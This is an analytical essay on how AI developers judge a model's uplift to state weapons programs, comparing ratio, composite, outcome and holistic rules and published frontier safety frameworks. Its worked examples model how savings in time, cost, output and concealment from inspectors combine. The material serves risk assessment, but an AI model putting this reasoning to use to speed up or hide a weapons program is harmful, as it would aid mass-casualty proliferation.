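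Koessler and colleagues argue that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is a serious objection to using the same ratio limit for novices and states, because doubling a tiny risk may still leave it tiny. The objection is weaker for state programs that aim at mass casualties, where even the smaller risks may be large enough to worry about. A developer could also require both a high ratio and a minimum absolute increase, calculated with the highest plausible chance of use. Intent would then matter only when the increase was small.

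Ratios also work badly when the starting chance is close to zero, as it may be for a novel weapon. Raising a program's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% gives a ratio of 10, although the increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the program had no chance without the model, the ratio is undefined. A limit on the difference between the two chances is therefore more useful for new designs.

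The cancellation also fails if the model helps some programs more than others. Suppose a model doubles program A's chance of success from 20% to 40% but leaves program B's at 50%, and an attack by either would cause the same harm. If both governments are equally likely to use their weapons, the total expected harm rises by a factor of 1.29. If A has a 5% chance of use and B has 0.1%, the factor is 1.95. If those chances are reversed, it is 1.01. The factor depends on intent because each government's chance of use affects how much of the total harm comes from its program. The developer can avoid this by calculating a separate ratio for each type of program and applying the limit to the highest. Here the highest is program A's ratio of 2, which doesn't depend on either government's intent.

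### Whether a model changes what governments intend

The ratio argument still depends on the model not changing a state's intent. Cross and Carus partly support this. They reject the idea that technology by itself leads states to adopt biological weapons, and they point out that the number of state programs has not risen despite enormous advances in biology. In their account, governments weigh military usefulness, internal and external threats, diplomatic costs and the interests of their own institutions. A model that saves a weapons program eight months changes few of these considerations.

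Poor Toulabi's results support the same conclusion. He finds no relationship between a state's economic development and its likelihood of starting a chemical, biological or nuclear program. This is mild evidence that lower costs would not lead many more states to start programs, though a country's wealth is a poor measure of what a program would cost it. He also finds that states usually start and end chemical and biological programs for combinations of reasons. They often started one after facing both domestic unrest and a foreign threat. A change of regime or joining the Chemical Weapons Convention was sometimes enough to end a program. An AI model is unlikely to affect most of these factors directly.

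But Cross and Carus also accept that capabilities, including potential ones, can shape intent. Influential scientists in Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States pressed for biological programs because they thought such weapons were possible, often with only vague ideas about how an army would use them. A model that made a weapon look easier to build could give scientists like these a stronger case.

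The historical record may also understate how much AI could change a state's intent. Cross and Carus think states have mostly avoided biological weapons because they had little military use. If so, past advances in biology may have had no effect on intent because they did not make the weapons more useful. A model that designed a more useful weapon would weaken the main reason for restraint. Cross and Carus also attribute the usefulness of these weapons to secrecy and deniability, so a model that helped a government hide its work might make the government more willing to use the weapons.

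The ratio is therefore most reliable when a model saves time or lowers costs, and least reliable when it helps with concealment or new designs. Suppose a model raises the chance of success by 20% and, because the government now expects to escape blame, the chance of use rises from 1% to 1.5%. The true ratio is 1.8, but a developer that assumes constant intent will calculate 1.2 and clear the model under a limit of 1.5. A developer could calculate the ratio again with a higher chance of use whenever a model helps with concealment or new designs. It would have to guess only the relative increase, which is easier than guessing the chance of use itself.

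### Harm without an attack

The formula gives no weight to a weapon that a government builds and never uses. Yet a government with a nuclear weapon could threaten its neighbours, and those neighbours might start programs of their own. A program can also cause an accident, which OpenAI includes among its CBRN risks. To include such harms, the developer can add a term, C, for the harm that a completed weapon causes if nobody uses it:

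H = N × p × (u × D + (1 − u) × C)

The new term can easily be larger than u × D. With a 1% chance of use and 100,000 deaths per attack, u × D is 1,000 deaths. If possession alone does harm that people consider as bad as 2,000 deaths, it accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The new term also makes the estimate less sensitive to intent. As the chance of use goes from 0.1% to 5%, the sum in brackets rises from 2,098 to 6,900, a little over threefold, while u × D alone rises 50-fold. The difficulty is now estimating C, because there is no agreed way to express coercion as a number of deaths.

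For biological weapons, C may be fairly small. Cross and Carus consider them ineffective as a strategic deterrent, because a government would have to announce that it had them, and nearly every state has joined the treaty that bans them. They think an arms race is highly unlikely, and note that years of Russian disinformation about American biological weapons have not led other countries to start programs. But they admit that the question has received little study, and in the Second World War the Allies overestimated what Germany had and organised biological programs so that they could retaliate if Germany attacked with such weapons.

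One kind of weapons program may also lead to another. Poor Toulabi finds that states which pursue or possess chemical weapons, or possess biological ones, are more likely to begin pursuing nuclear weapons, but that states with nuclear programs are no more or less likely to pursue the other two. The same hostile neighbour or insecure ruler could explain both programs, so this does not show that one causes the other. If one program does lead to another, a model that helps a state complete a chemical weapon also adds some nuclear risk, which a calculation for chemical weapons alone would leave out.

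Suspicion of a weapons program can also do great harm. The main justification for the 2003 invasion was Iraq's supposed weapons programs, but a US government report later concluded that Iraq had ended them about a decade before the invasion. If AI models help real programs stay hidden, an innocent government may find it harder to convince others that it has no program. Even under the longer formula, a repeat of the Iraq case would count as no harm, because N includes only programs that exist.

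## Overall judgement in place of a fixed rule

Under overall judgement, the developer weighs everything it knows about a model and justifies its verdict in writing. This requires neither a score nor a probability that a government will use its weapon.

The best argument for this approach is that evidence about weapons programs comes in forms that don't fit on one scale. A developer may have timed trials, specialists' opinions, records of attempted misuse and a briefing from an intelligence agency. Suppose a model scores below the cutoff on every test, but two veteran specialists separately report that it solved the problem that had held up their work for years. Under a formula with no entry for such reports, the model would pass, but a panel could decide that the reports matter more than the test scores.

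### From fixed tests to written arguments

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic moved towards overall judgement, replacing this approach with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The new process drew on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

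An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody has tested whether a model helps a program hide, the developer can't rely on the absence of bad results. It has to give some other reason to believe the help is small.

The second step came with the 2026 policy, which asks the developer for a "strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make named groups of people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The groups vary by risk, from individuals and small teams for known chemical and biological weapons to teams backed by top-tier states for automated research. Anthropic says it chose this approach because fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid and because it could not yet specify which tests would be conclusive.

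This wording suits combined gains, because any kind of help can make a government more likely to cause harm. But the 2026 argument applies only once a model has crossed a threshold, whereas the 2024 case was about whether a model was near one. A model that gives a state program four moderate gains but can't replace a specialist stays below CB-2, so the recommendation to make a strong argument about well-resourced actors doesn't apply to it. Anthropic's periodic risk reports must still assess the remaining risk from each threat it tracks, and they may cover some of these gains.

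### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI sets pass marks for its tests in advance, but as with GPT-Rosalind-6, reaching them doesn't settle a model's rating. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls for "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes evidence beyond the tests, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous abilities.

According to the framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Astra is the clearest recent example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had not classified the model as Critical, but it had already paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's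 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, so some protections were in place several weeks before the confirmation. Help Net Security says OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

A developer that follows this practice still has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate. Suppose its experts think there is a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold. The developer will clear the model if its cutoff for "ruled out" is 20%, but not if the cutoff is 5%. OpenAI doesn't publish a cutoff, and it says that it has followed this practice, not that it always will. The standard a developer chooses can easily decide a close case. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called the verdict much less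 clear than earlier ones, so a developer that had to rule the threshold out might have reached the opposite verdict.

### Four moderate gains, argued in writing

If the model no longer reduced the need for specialists in the invented program with five modest gains, four gains would remain: savings of 8 months and $25 million, 15% more output and a 7-point cut in the chance of detection. To judge them together, the developer could write down the following.

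| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Actor | a government with 200 trained staff, a budget of $200 million and regular inspections |
| Baseline | the tools of 2023 |
| Claim | the model adds less than 5 percentage points to the program's chance of success within ten years |
| Evidence | timed trials for the saving in months; specialists' estimates for cost and output; no direct test of concealment |
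| Reasoning | the program's main obstacle is stage C, where the model helps very little |
| Estimate | 3 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 |
| What would overturn the claim | an experienced team finishes a harmless stand-in for stage C over 20% sooner with the model, or a test shows that the model cuts the chance of detection by more than 10 points |

The estimate of 3 points supports the claim, but the range is too wide to settle it. A developer that relies on its best estimate would clear this model. One that has to rule out that the model reaches the threshold would apply the stronger safeguards, at least until a test of concealment narrowed the range.

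The last row makes the judgement refutable. If a trial showed the team finishing stage C 30% sooner, the developer would have to withdraw the claim or find a new reason for it. If the developer had written only that the model "provides limited overall uplift", it could have reconciled almost any later result with that sentence. A critic could also dispute the entry on reasoning by arguing that inspection is the main obstacle in some programs, so the modest help with concealment matters more than the developer thinks.

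Published policies already require parts of this record. Anthropic's risk reports have to set out the threats considered, the evidence, the safeguards and the reasoning behind the conclusions. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. Neither company has to quantify the claim itself, and Anthropic does not define "significantly more likely".

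At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. At least 200 employees see the full text. The board and the trust are required to approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. That could well be the case for four moderate gains, because a government might get similar help elsewhere.

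At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group reviews every close case.

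### Weights that nobody wrote down

A panel that weighs four gains without a formula still gives each some weight, but outsiders can't see the weights, and the panel may not know them either. Its members could agree that a model is acceptable while disagreeing about whether eight months or seven points of concealment is the more serious gain. The next panel might weigh the same gains differently without anyone noticing.

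With enough published detail, an outsider could catch some inconsistencies. Suppose a developer judges three models that differ only in two respects.

| Model | Months saved | Cut in the chance of detection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 points | below the threshold |
| Q | 5 | 10 points | above the threshold |
| R | 2 | 13 points | below the threshold |

Q saves three months less than P but cuts the chance of detection by three more points. If the developer adds up weighted gains and compares the total with a fixed cut-off, the first two verdicts imply that a point of concealment counts for more than a month. R saves three months less than Q and cuts the chance of detection by another three points, so it should be above the threshold too. No fixed pair of weights fits all three verdicts. The developer might have a good explanation, perhaps that gains in concealment stop mattering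 beyond ten points, but it would at least have to give one, and outsiders can't ask for it if the developer publishes only the verdicts.

Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, writing that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment and that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

### The December 2025 assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, provides the fullest evidence of how little outsiders can check. Its 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The assessors scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of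 18%.

The scores for quantified thresholds were lower still.

| What the assessors looked for | Highest score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds defined in words | 50% | 25% |
| Risk thresholds defined in numbers | 25% | 10% |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | 0% |
| Acceptable risk as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and the AI company Magic shared the top score of 25% for numerical risk thresholds. The assessors' example from OpenAI is about how quickly AI improves itself, so it doesn't apply to weapons programs. The assessors also object to phrases such as "meaningful uplift" when a company doesn't explain what counts as meaningful.

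These low scores support the criticism that outsiders have little to check, but they don't show that the companies judge badly. The assessors read only published frameworks, so a company with careful private methods could score poorly. They also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one. A company that relies on overall judgement was almost bound to lose marks under these criteria. The Anthropic policy they graded dates from May 2025, before the move to strong arguments.

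The assessment shows why visible weights are useful. Anthropic leads OpenAI overall by one point, 34% to 33%. But if a reader thinks governance should not count and averages only the other three groups, OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29%. A reader could not make this change to a holistic judgement, because it would have no separate scores or weights.

### Whether a made-up number is worse

Defenders of judgement can reply that false precision is worse than no number. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 12 months without evidence that 12 is better than 6 or 20. Staff may treat a model that saves 11 months as safe, and an auditor can confirm only that they applied an arbitrary limit correctly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, and suggests that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

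Comparisons with other industries don't settle the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. But those industries developed their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, and no AI developer has a comparable record of AI-assisted weapons programs.

The reply is persuasive against a single exact limit, but much less so against a range. A developer that writes "1 to 9 points, most likely 3" is open about its uncertainty and gives critics something definite to dispute. If it leaves the number out, the uncertainty remains, and it is harder to see how the developer dealt with it.

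A better reason to withhold some details is that a public report naming the stage where a model helps most could show a government how to use it. If those details are withheld, someone outside the company could still read the full argument in private.

### External review

Under Anthropic's policy for such a review, the reviewer receives the risk report with almost nothing removed, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. The comments cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the public redactions were justified. Apart from confidentiality, Anthropic places no limits on what the reviewer can publish.

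A reviewer with this access could read the reasoning about all four gains and challenge it. METR reviewed part of the February 2026 risk report and found a possibility that Anthropic's argument had overlooked, which suggests that this can work. But the policy requires a review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-2 would not be enough to require one, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. The reviewer also receives the report around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so the comments may arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board's own review, but doesn't yet require it.

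Other arrangements are looser. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. In the SaferAI assessment, all twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, although Anthropic's newer terms for reviewers go some way towards such a promise.

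*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes third-party assessment of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. It acknowledges that some systems may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores. A specialised biology model could be one, so reviewing AI systems for their use in state weapons programs may require an additional trigger.

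Reviewers also need to know something about the weapons programs. An outside scientist can spot a gap in the reasoning but may have no way to check the claim that stage C is the main obstacle. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. For state programs, at least one reviewer should probably have access to government intelligence, even if that person can publish very little.

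Reviewers bring their own unstated weights, so a second opinion does not automatically make a judgement more reliable. Two panels could be given the same evidence, with each reaching a verdict before it sees the other's or the developer's. If they often disagree, the outcome depends too much on who is on the panel. The developer and the reviewers could also publish in advance their verdicts on a few hypothetical models, including one with four moderate gains. If the developer called that model too dangerous and later cleared a real one with larger gains of the same kinds, it would have to explain what had changed.

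## How gains in time, cost, scale and concealment combine

The combined effect of several gains depends on which stages of the weapons program have to succeed, which ones run in parallel, and how the government uses the time and money it saves. Depending on these factors, the same five gains can triple the expected harm from a program or raise it by only a tenth. Two panels with the same evidence may therefore disagree because they make different assumptions about the program.

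### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a program has four stages and fails if any stage fails. With a 50% chance of success at each stage, its overall chance is 6.25% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A model that raises the chance at each stage to 60% raises the overall chance to 12.96%. That is a 2.07-fold increase overall from a 1.2-fold increase at each stage, so averaging the four gains would understate their combined effect.

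*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) bases a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. It is named after the small part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Each task in the model has a quality between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's value that survives the task, and expected output depends on all the qualities multiplied together. Within a single chain of tasks, a firm can't replace one good worker with two poor ones. Anthropic's threshold on scarce expertise relies on much the same idea, that a large staff of competent biologists can't replace one world-leading specialist.

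The formula also implies that improving one task adds more when the other tasks are likely to succeed. Raising one stage from 50% to 60% adds 1.25 percentage points to the overall chance of success if the other three stages are at 50%, but 7.3 points if they are at 90%. A well-staffed state program can therefore gain more from one narrow kind of help than a weak group can. It has less room to improve, though, since a stage at 90% can't rise by a fifth. Raising all four stages from 90% to 95% multiplies the overall chance by only 1.24, but still adds almost 16 points, compared with under 7 for raising all four from 50% to 60%.

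Gains multiply like this only if failures at different stages are independent, as Kremer assumes. Suppose instead that all four stages succeed in a well-run program and all fail in a badly run one, and that half of all programs are well run. Each stage still has a 50% chance of success, but so does the whole program. If a model raises each stage's chance to 60%, the program's chance also rises to 60%, an increase by a factor of 1.2, not 2.07.

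If a program can try each stage twice, its chance of passing each stage is 75% without the model and 84% with it, so the model raises its overall chance from 32% to 50%, a factor of 1.57. Allowing a second attempt at each stage raises the overall chance from 6.25% to 32% without any improvement in skill. A model that only saved time could therefore help more than one that only raised the chance of success per attempt to 60%, provided the government used the time to repeat failed stages.

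If a program has two independent routes to the same result and needs only one to succeed, improving both raises the overall chance of success by a smaller factor than it raises each route's chance. Two routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance overall. Raising each to 60%, a factor of 1.2, raises the overall chance to 84%, a factor of only 1.12.

### Bottlenecks and the critical path

Gains in time do not multiply in this way. Suppose stages A, B and C take 6 months each and stage D takes 30. The table shows how many months the program takes if a model halves the time that some stages take. In the right-hand column, A, B and C still run one after another, but at the same time as D.

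| What the model halves | All stages in series | A, B and C alongside D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 39 | 30 |
| D | 33 | 18 |
| All four stages | 24 | 15 |

If the four stages run in series, halving the three short ones saves 9 of 48 months, or 19%, although the average of the four gains (50%, 50%, 50% and zero) is 37.5%. If the short stages run alongside the long one, D, the same help saves no time because the program still has to wait for D. A model that halves only D has an average gain of 12.5%, but it saves 31% of the time in series and 40% in parallel.

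The right-hand column also shows how one gain can change the value of another. Halving the short stages alone saves nothing and halving D alone saves 12 months, but doing both saves 15, because once D takes 15 months the short stages form the longer chain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds something similar for ordinary jobs, where automating one task changes the return on automating the others. It criticises the widely used indices that add up each task's exposure to automation, and argues that the structure of the bottlenecks matters, not the average exposure.

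The order of tasks can affect the gains from AI even when all the tasks run in series. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) takes hand-offs into account and argues that the gains from automation depend partly on how tasks are arranged in a workflow, as well as on the share of tasks that AI can do. Suppose a model saves 3 months on each of two stages, but every hand-off between staff and model takes a month of checking. If the two stages are adjacent, there are two hand-offs, one to the model and one back, and the net saving is 4 months. If a stage that only staff can do separates them, there are four hand-offs and the net saving is 2 months.

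A project's critical path is its longest chain of dependent tasks. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) sets out the mathematics for abstract tasks. For given task lengths, the shortest time in which a project can finish is the length of this path. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) applies project-management methods to a government's first small batch of weapons. It estimates the time, labour, energy and money for each task at a normal and an expedited pace, then calculates the earliest completion date at two levels of resources. It says a government can finish sooner either by choosing a quicker technology, which uses more of its limited resources, or by putting more resources into the critical tasks.

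*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) uses a model, rather than observations of real projects, to examine how an outside power could delay such a project the most. In the model, the government running the project sees every delay and rearranges its plans to lose as little time as possible. It could choose among three technologies, and one task common to all three remained a weak point however much effort the outside power made. By the same reasoning, an AI model's help with a task that every route shares should matter more than equal help with one that a program can avoid.

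These calculations treat each task as having a known length, but research stages can overrun. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, instead use the expected length of the whole project, which can change the estimated value of AI help. Suppose a 30-month stage runs alongside another that takes either 12 or 36 months, with equal chances. The second stage averages 24 months, but in half of all cases it delays the program by 6 months. Halving the second stage's length removes that delay and saves 3 months on average. A calculation based on the average length of each stage would put the saving at zero.

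### Weak links in output

Inputs can also limit how much a program produces. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe "weak links" in an economy with the formula

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if every task but one had unlimited output, total output would only equal the output of that one task.

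The best measurements of this effect come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for software projects, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all the tools together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished software. The study attributes the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing the code, and estimates an elasticity of 0.25.

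With four equal inputs and that elasticity, doubling three of them raises output by 43%, compared with 75% if the four gains were simply averaged. Even unlimited amounts of those three inputs would raise output by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, and nobody has published comparable figures for a weapons program.

The formula applies to the inputs a program has after the model has helped, not to ratings of the help. If the program can already buy what it needs, a model that gives no help with purchasing creates no bottleneck. For the same reason, one large gain may be enough if it affects the only input in short supply.

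### One gain recorded twice

A program with 100 staff that takes four years uses 400 person-years of labour. If a model shortens the program to three years, it uses 300. An assessor who recorded both a 25% saving in time and a 25% saving in labour costs would count the same gain twice, since the labour saving comes entirely from the shorter schedule. The model would save labour separately only if the program also needed fewer people while it ran. With 90 staff for three years, it would use 270 person-years, a further saving of 30.

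The government can also choose which form the saving takes. If the model removes 100 person-years of work from a four-year program with 100 staff, the government can keep all 100 and finish in three years, or keep the four-year schedule with 75 staff. It can't have both savings in full, but an assessor who tests one team for speed and another for staff numbers might record both.

The invented program with five modest gains has the same problem. With the model, its length fell from 60 months to 52 and its cost from $200 million to $175 million. If the cost consists of salaries and other monthly expenses, the shorter schedule alone would reduce it to about $173 million, so the cost saving may not be a separate gain. Similarly, a constant monthly risk that gives a 50% chance of detection over 60 months gives 45% over 52 months. The assessors recorded 43%, so about five points of the seven-point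 drop come from finishing sooner and only two from better concealment.

This overlap is large enough to change whether the model is flagged. The five ratios of gain to limit add up to 2.43 as recorded, but to 1.61 without the cost saving and the overlapping part of the concealment gain. A composite score with a cut-off of 2 would flag the model only on the first total.

Assessors can avoid the overlap by measuring each gain with the others held fixed. To test for a separate cost saving, for example, they can estimate what the program would cost if it used the model but still took 60 months. A saving in time can still add to the harm in two ways, and an estimate of harm should include both. Finishing early gives inspectors less time to find the program, and it gives the government the weapon for longer.

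### Time and concealment

If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a program each year it runs, its chance of staying hidden for five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80⁵ | 33% |
| One year less | 0.80⁴ | 41% |
| Yearly chance of detection cut to 15% | 0.85⁵ | 44% |
| Both | 0.85⁴ | 52% |

The changes add 8 and 12 percentage points separately and 19 together. Adding the separate gains is almost exactly right here, but only because of the numbers chosen. Multiplying the two separate factors, 1.25 and 1.35, would give a result of 55%, which is too high. Each change makes the other slightly less valuable, because the year that the program no longer needs would have carried a 15% risk instead of 20%.

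The two changes may also conflict. If the government finishes in three years by hiring more people and building larger sites, it may become easier to find. If its yearly chance of detection rises to 35%, its chance of staying hidden for all three years is 27%, lower than the 33% it had on the five-year schedule. The effect on concealment depends on how the program saves time. A model that replaces slow desk work probably doesn't make the program more visible, but one that helps it expand might.

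The yearly risk of detection can also change during a program. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models concealment tools as improving smoothly, driven by commercial technology, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. If the yearly chance of detection rises from 20% to 40% for the last two years of a five-year program, the chance of staying hidden throughout falls to 18%. Finishing a year early then raises it to 31%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 8 points at a constant 20% risk. The paper presents its model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast.

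It also describes three strategies that governments switch between: building up civilian capabilities while putting off a decision on weapons, working in secret, and racing openly for a bomb. A government that was waiting may start secret work if detection weakens, and one working in secret may start to race if it fears exposure. A model that improves concealment could therefore change a government's strategy as well as how likely inspectors are to find its program. The table above leaves out the effect on strategy.

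### Scale up to the next limit

Suppose a program makes 100 units of a weapon a year, but its armed forces can store and field only 120. A model that raises output to 115 increases the usable total by 15%. One that raises output to 150 increases the usable total by only 20%, because the forces can't use more than 120 units. If the same model also helps raise that limit to 150, the usable total rises by the full 50%. An assessor who measured each kind of help separately would record a 20% gain from the help with production and none from the help with storage and fielding, because the program was not using all of its original capacity.

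Harm may also stop rising in proportion to output before the program reaches such a limit. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can cause large losses. If a society depends on such chains, a small stock of weapons could do most of the damage of a large one. A government's first few weapons would then matter much more than its next hundred, and a gain in scale would be most dangerous in a program that could otherwise produce almost nothing.

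### Savings that a government spends again

So far, a cost saving has just made the program cheaper, but a government that wants a weapon badly will probably spend the money on the program. The project model of Brown and colleagues (2005) includes a budget for buying speed. If a government shortens stage k by eₖ months at a price of mₖ per month, its plan has to satisfy

m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + … + mₙeₙ ≤ M,

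where M is the money available. Each stage also has a minimum length that no amount of money can reduce.

Suppose a model saves $20 million on purchasing for the program with stages of 6, 6, 6 and 30 months in series. If each month cut from stage D costs $2 million and D can't take less than 24 months, the government can spend $12 million of the savings to finish in 42 months instead of 48. An assessor would have recorded only a saving in cost. If D was already at its minimum length, the government couldn't shorten it and would have to find another use for the $20 million.

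Trying to finish a project in less than the minimum time can backfire. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, describes an Iraqi team leader in 1987 who expected a job to take two years but told his superior, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, that it would take one. His superior gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first test.

Savings on labour can produce further gains in the same way. A government that budgeted for 400 person-years and now needs 300 could use the difference to employ 133 people for three years instead of 100. The labour saving is only the time saving measured in another unit, but it frees money that the government can spend.

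A large saving may also pay for something that a small one can't. Suppose a government has $200 million for a program that costs $200 million and has a 30% chance of success. If a model halves the cost, the government can run two independent programs, with a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. If the model cuts the cost by an eighth, the government still can't afford a second program. The chance of success therefore rises in jumps as costs fall, and a composite score that weights every million dollars saved equally would not reflect those jumps.

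Developers could take an approach from the 2009 study, in which the program always replans to finish as early as possible. They would estimate the harm after the government had made the best use of every gain, including its spare money and staff. Spare money that the government spends on speed would then count as a saving in time rather than in cost.

### One program under four rules

We can now apply the four rules that have a formula or a fixed test to the invented program with five modest gains. Suppose its assessors record the same gains as before but don't know which of three versions of the program they are assessing.

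In version 1, the program has enough money and specialists, can use everything it makes, and finishes 8 months sooner with the model. In version 2, the model saves 8 months on a stage that runs alongside a longer one, so the program still takes 60 months, and it can use only 105 of the 115 units it makes each year. Version 3 is like version 1, except that the government can recruit only eight specialists. The model reduces the number of specialists the program needs from ten to eight and raises its chance of solving its technical problems from 20% to 40%.

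The outcome rule here limits the ratio of harm with the model to harm without it, so the chance that the government uses the weapon cancels out. In version 1, the government has the weapon for 68 of the first 120 months instead of 60 (a factor of 1.13), its chance of staying hidden rises from 50% to 57% (1.14), and its output rises by 15% (1.15). Multiplying these factors gives a ratio of 1.49, assuming harm is proportional to output. In version 2, the chance of staying hidden over the full 60 months rises only to 52% and usable output rises by 5%, for a ratio of 1.10. In version 3, the chance of success doubles, which brings the ratio to 2.97.

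| Rule | Result and limit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | largest ratio of gain to limit is 0.67; limit 1 | below | below | below |
| Scarce expertise | program still needs 8 specialists; limit 0 | below | below | below |
| Composite, gains as recorded | ratios total 2.43; cut-off 2 | above | above | above |
| Composite, overlaps removed | ratios total 1.61; cut-off 2 | below | below | below |
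| Outcome | ratio of harm; limit 1.5 | below (1.49) | below (1.10) | above (2.97) |

Only the outcome rule gives different verdicts on the three versions, because the other rules depend only on the list of gains. In version 3, the any-one and scarce-expertise rules both clear a model that almost triples the expected harm. This is a particular problem for the scarce-expertise rule, because the model relieves a shortage of specialists. Reducing the number of specialists needed from ten to eight would make little difference if the government could recruit twelve, and would still leave it three short if it could recruit only five.

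If assessors leave the overlaps in, the composite score flags version 3, the dangerous case, but it also flags version 2, where the model barely helps. Removing the overlaps makes the score a more accurate measure of the gains, but it then misses version 3. Assessors can't fix this with more careful arithmetic if they don't know what limits the program.

Even under the outcome rule, a small change to version 1 reverses the result. If the government uses the $25 million it saves to finish another two months sooner, it has the weapon for 70 months, and its chance of staying hidden rises to 58%. The ratio becomes 1.56, which puts the model over the limit. The comparison also unfairly favors the outcome rule, because the rule uses facts about the program that the example simply states. A real developer could apply the limit to the highest ratio among several plausible versions, which would have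 put this model over the limit. But if the developer accepts every version that someone can imagine, a small gain will nearly always be decisive in one of them, so it needs some evidence about which versions resemble real programs.

### What past programs can show

The history of nuclear programs gives some support to the bottleneck view. Hymans counts seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched projects from 1970 onwards, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Nuclear technology had spread widely by then, so the later programs should have found the technical work easier. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* makes the same argument and reports that the pattern holds under other ways of classifying the projects.

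Hymans blames management, arguing that many of the later programs belonged to governments that bullied their scientists and politicised technical decisions. By 1991 Iraq had spent $1 billion over ten years, built large and well-equipped facilities, and hidden most of the program, but had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in its crates. Both programs had money and equipment, and Iraq's also had concealment, but more of each would apparently have helped little.

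If he is right, failures at different stages share a cause, and gains at separate stages would multiply less than Kremer's formula implies. An AI model can't make a ruler respect his scientists, but it might let a program get by with fewer of them. That could make bad management less damaging, though there is no historical evidence on this.

There are other explanations for the slowdown. Hymans accepts that export controls and inspections closed off the easiest routes, but he thinks they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, too late to explain the whole slowdown. With only seventeen projects, it is also hard to separate the effects of management, inspections and the technology available to each country.

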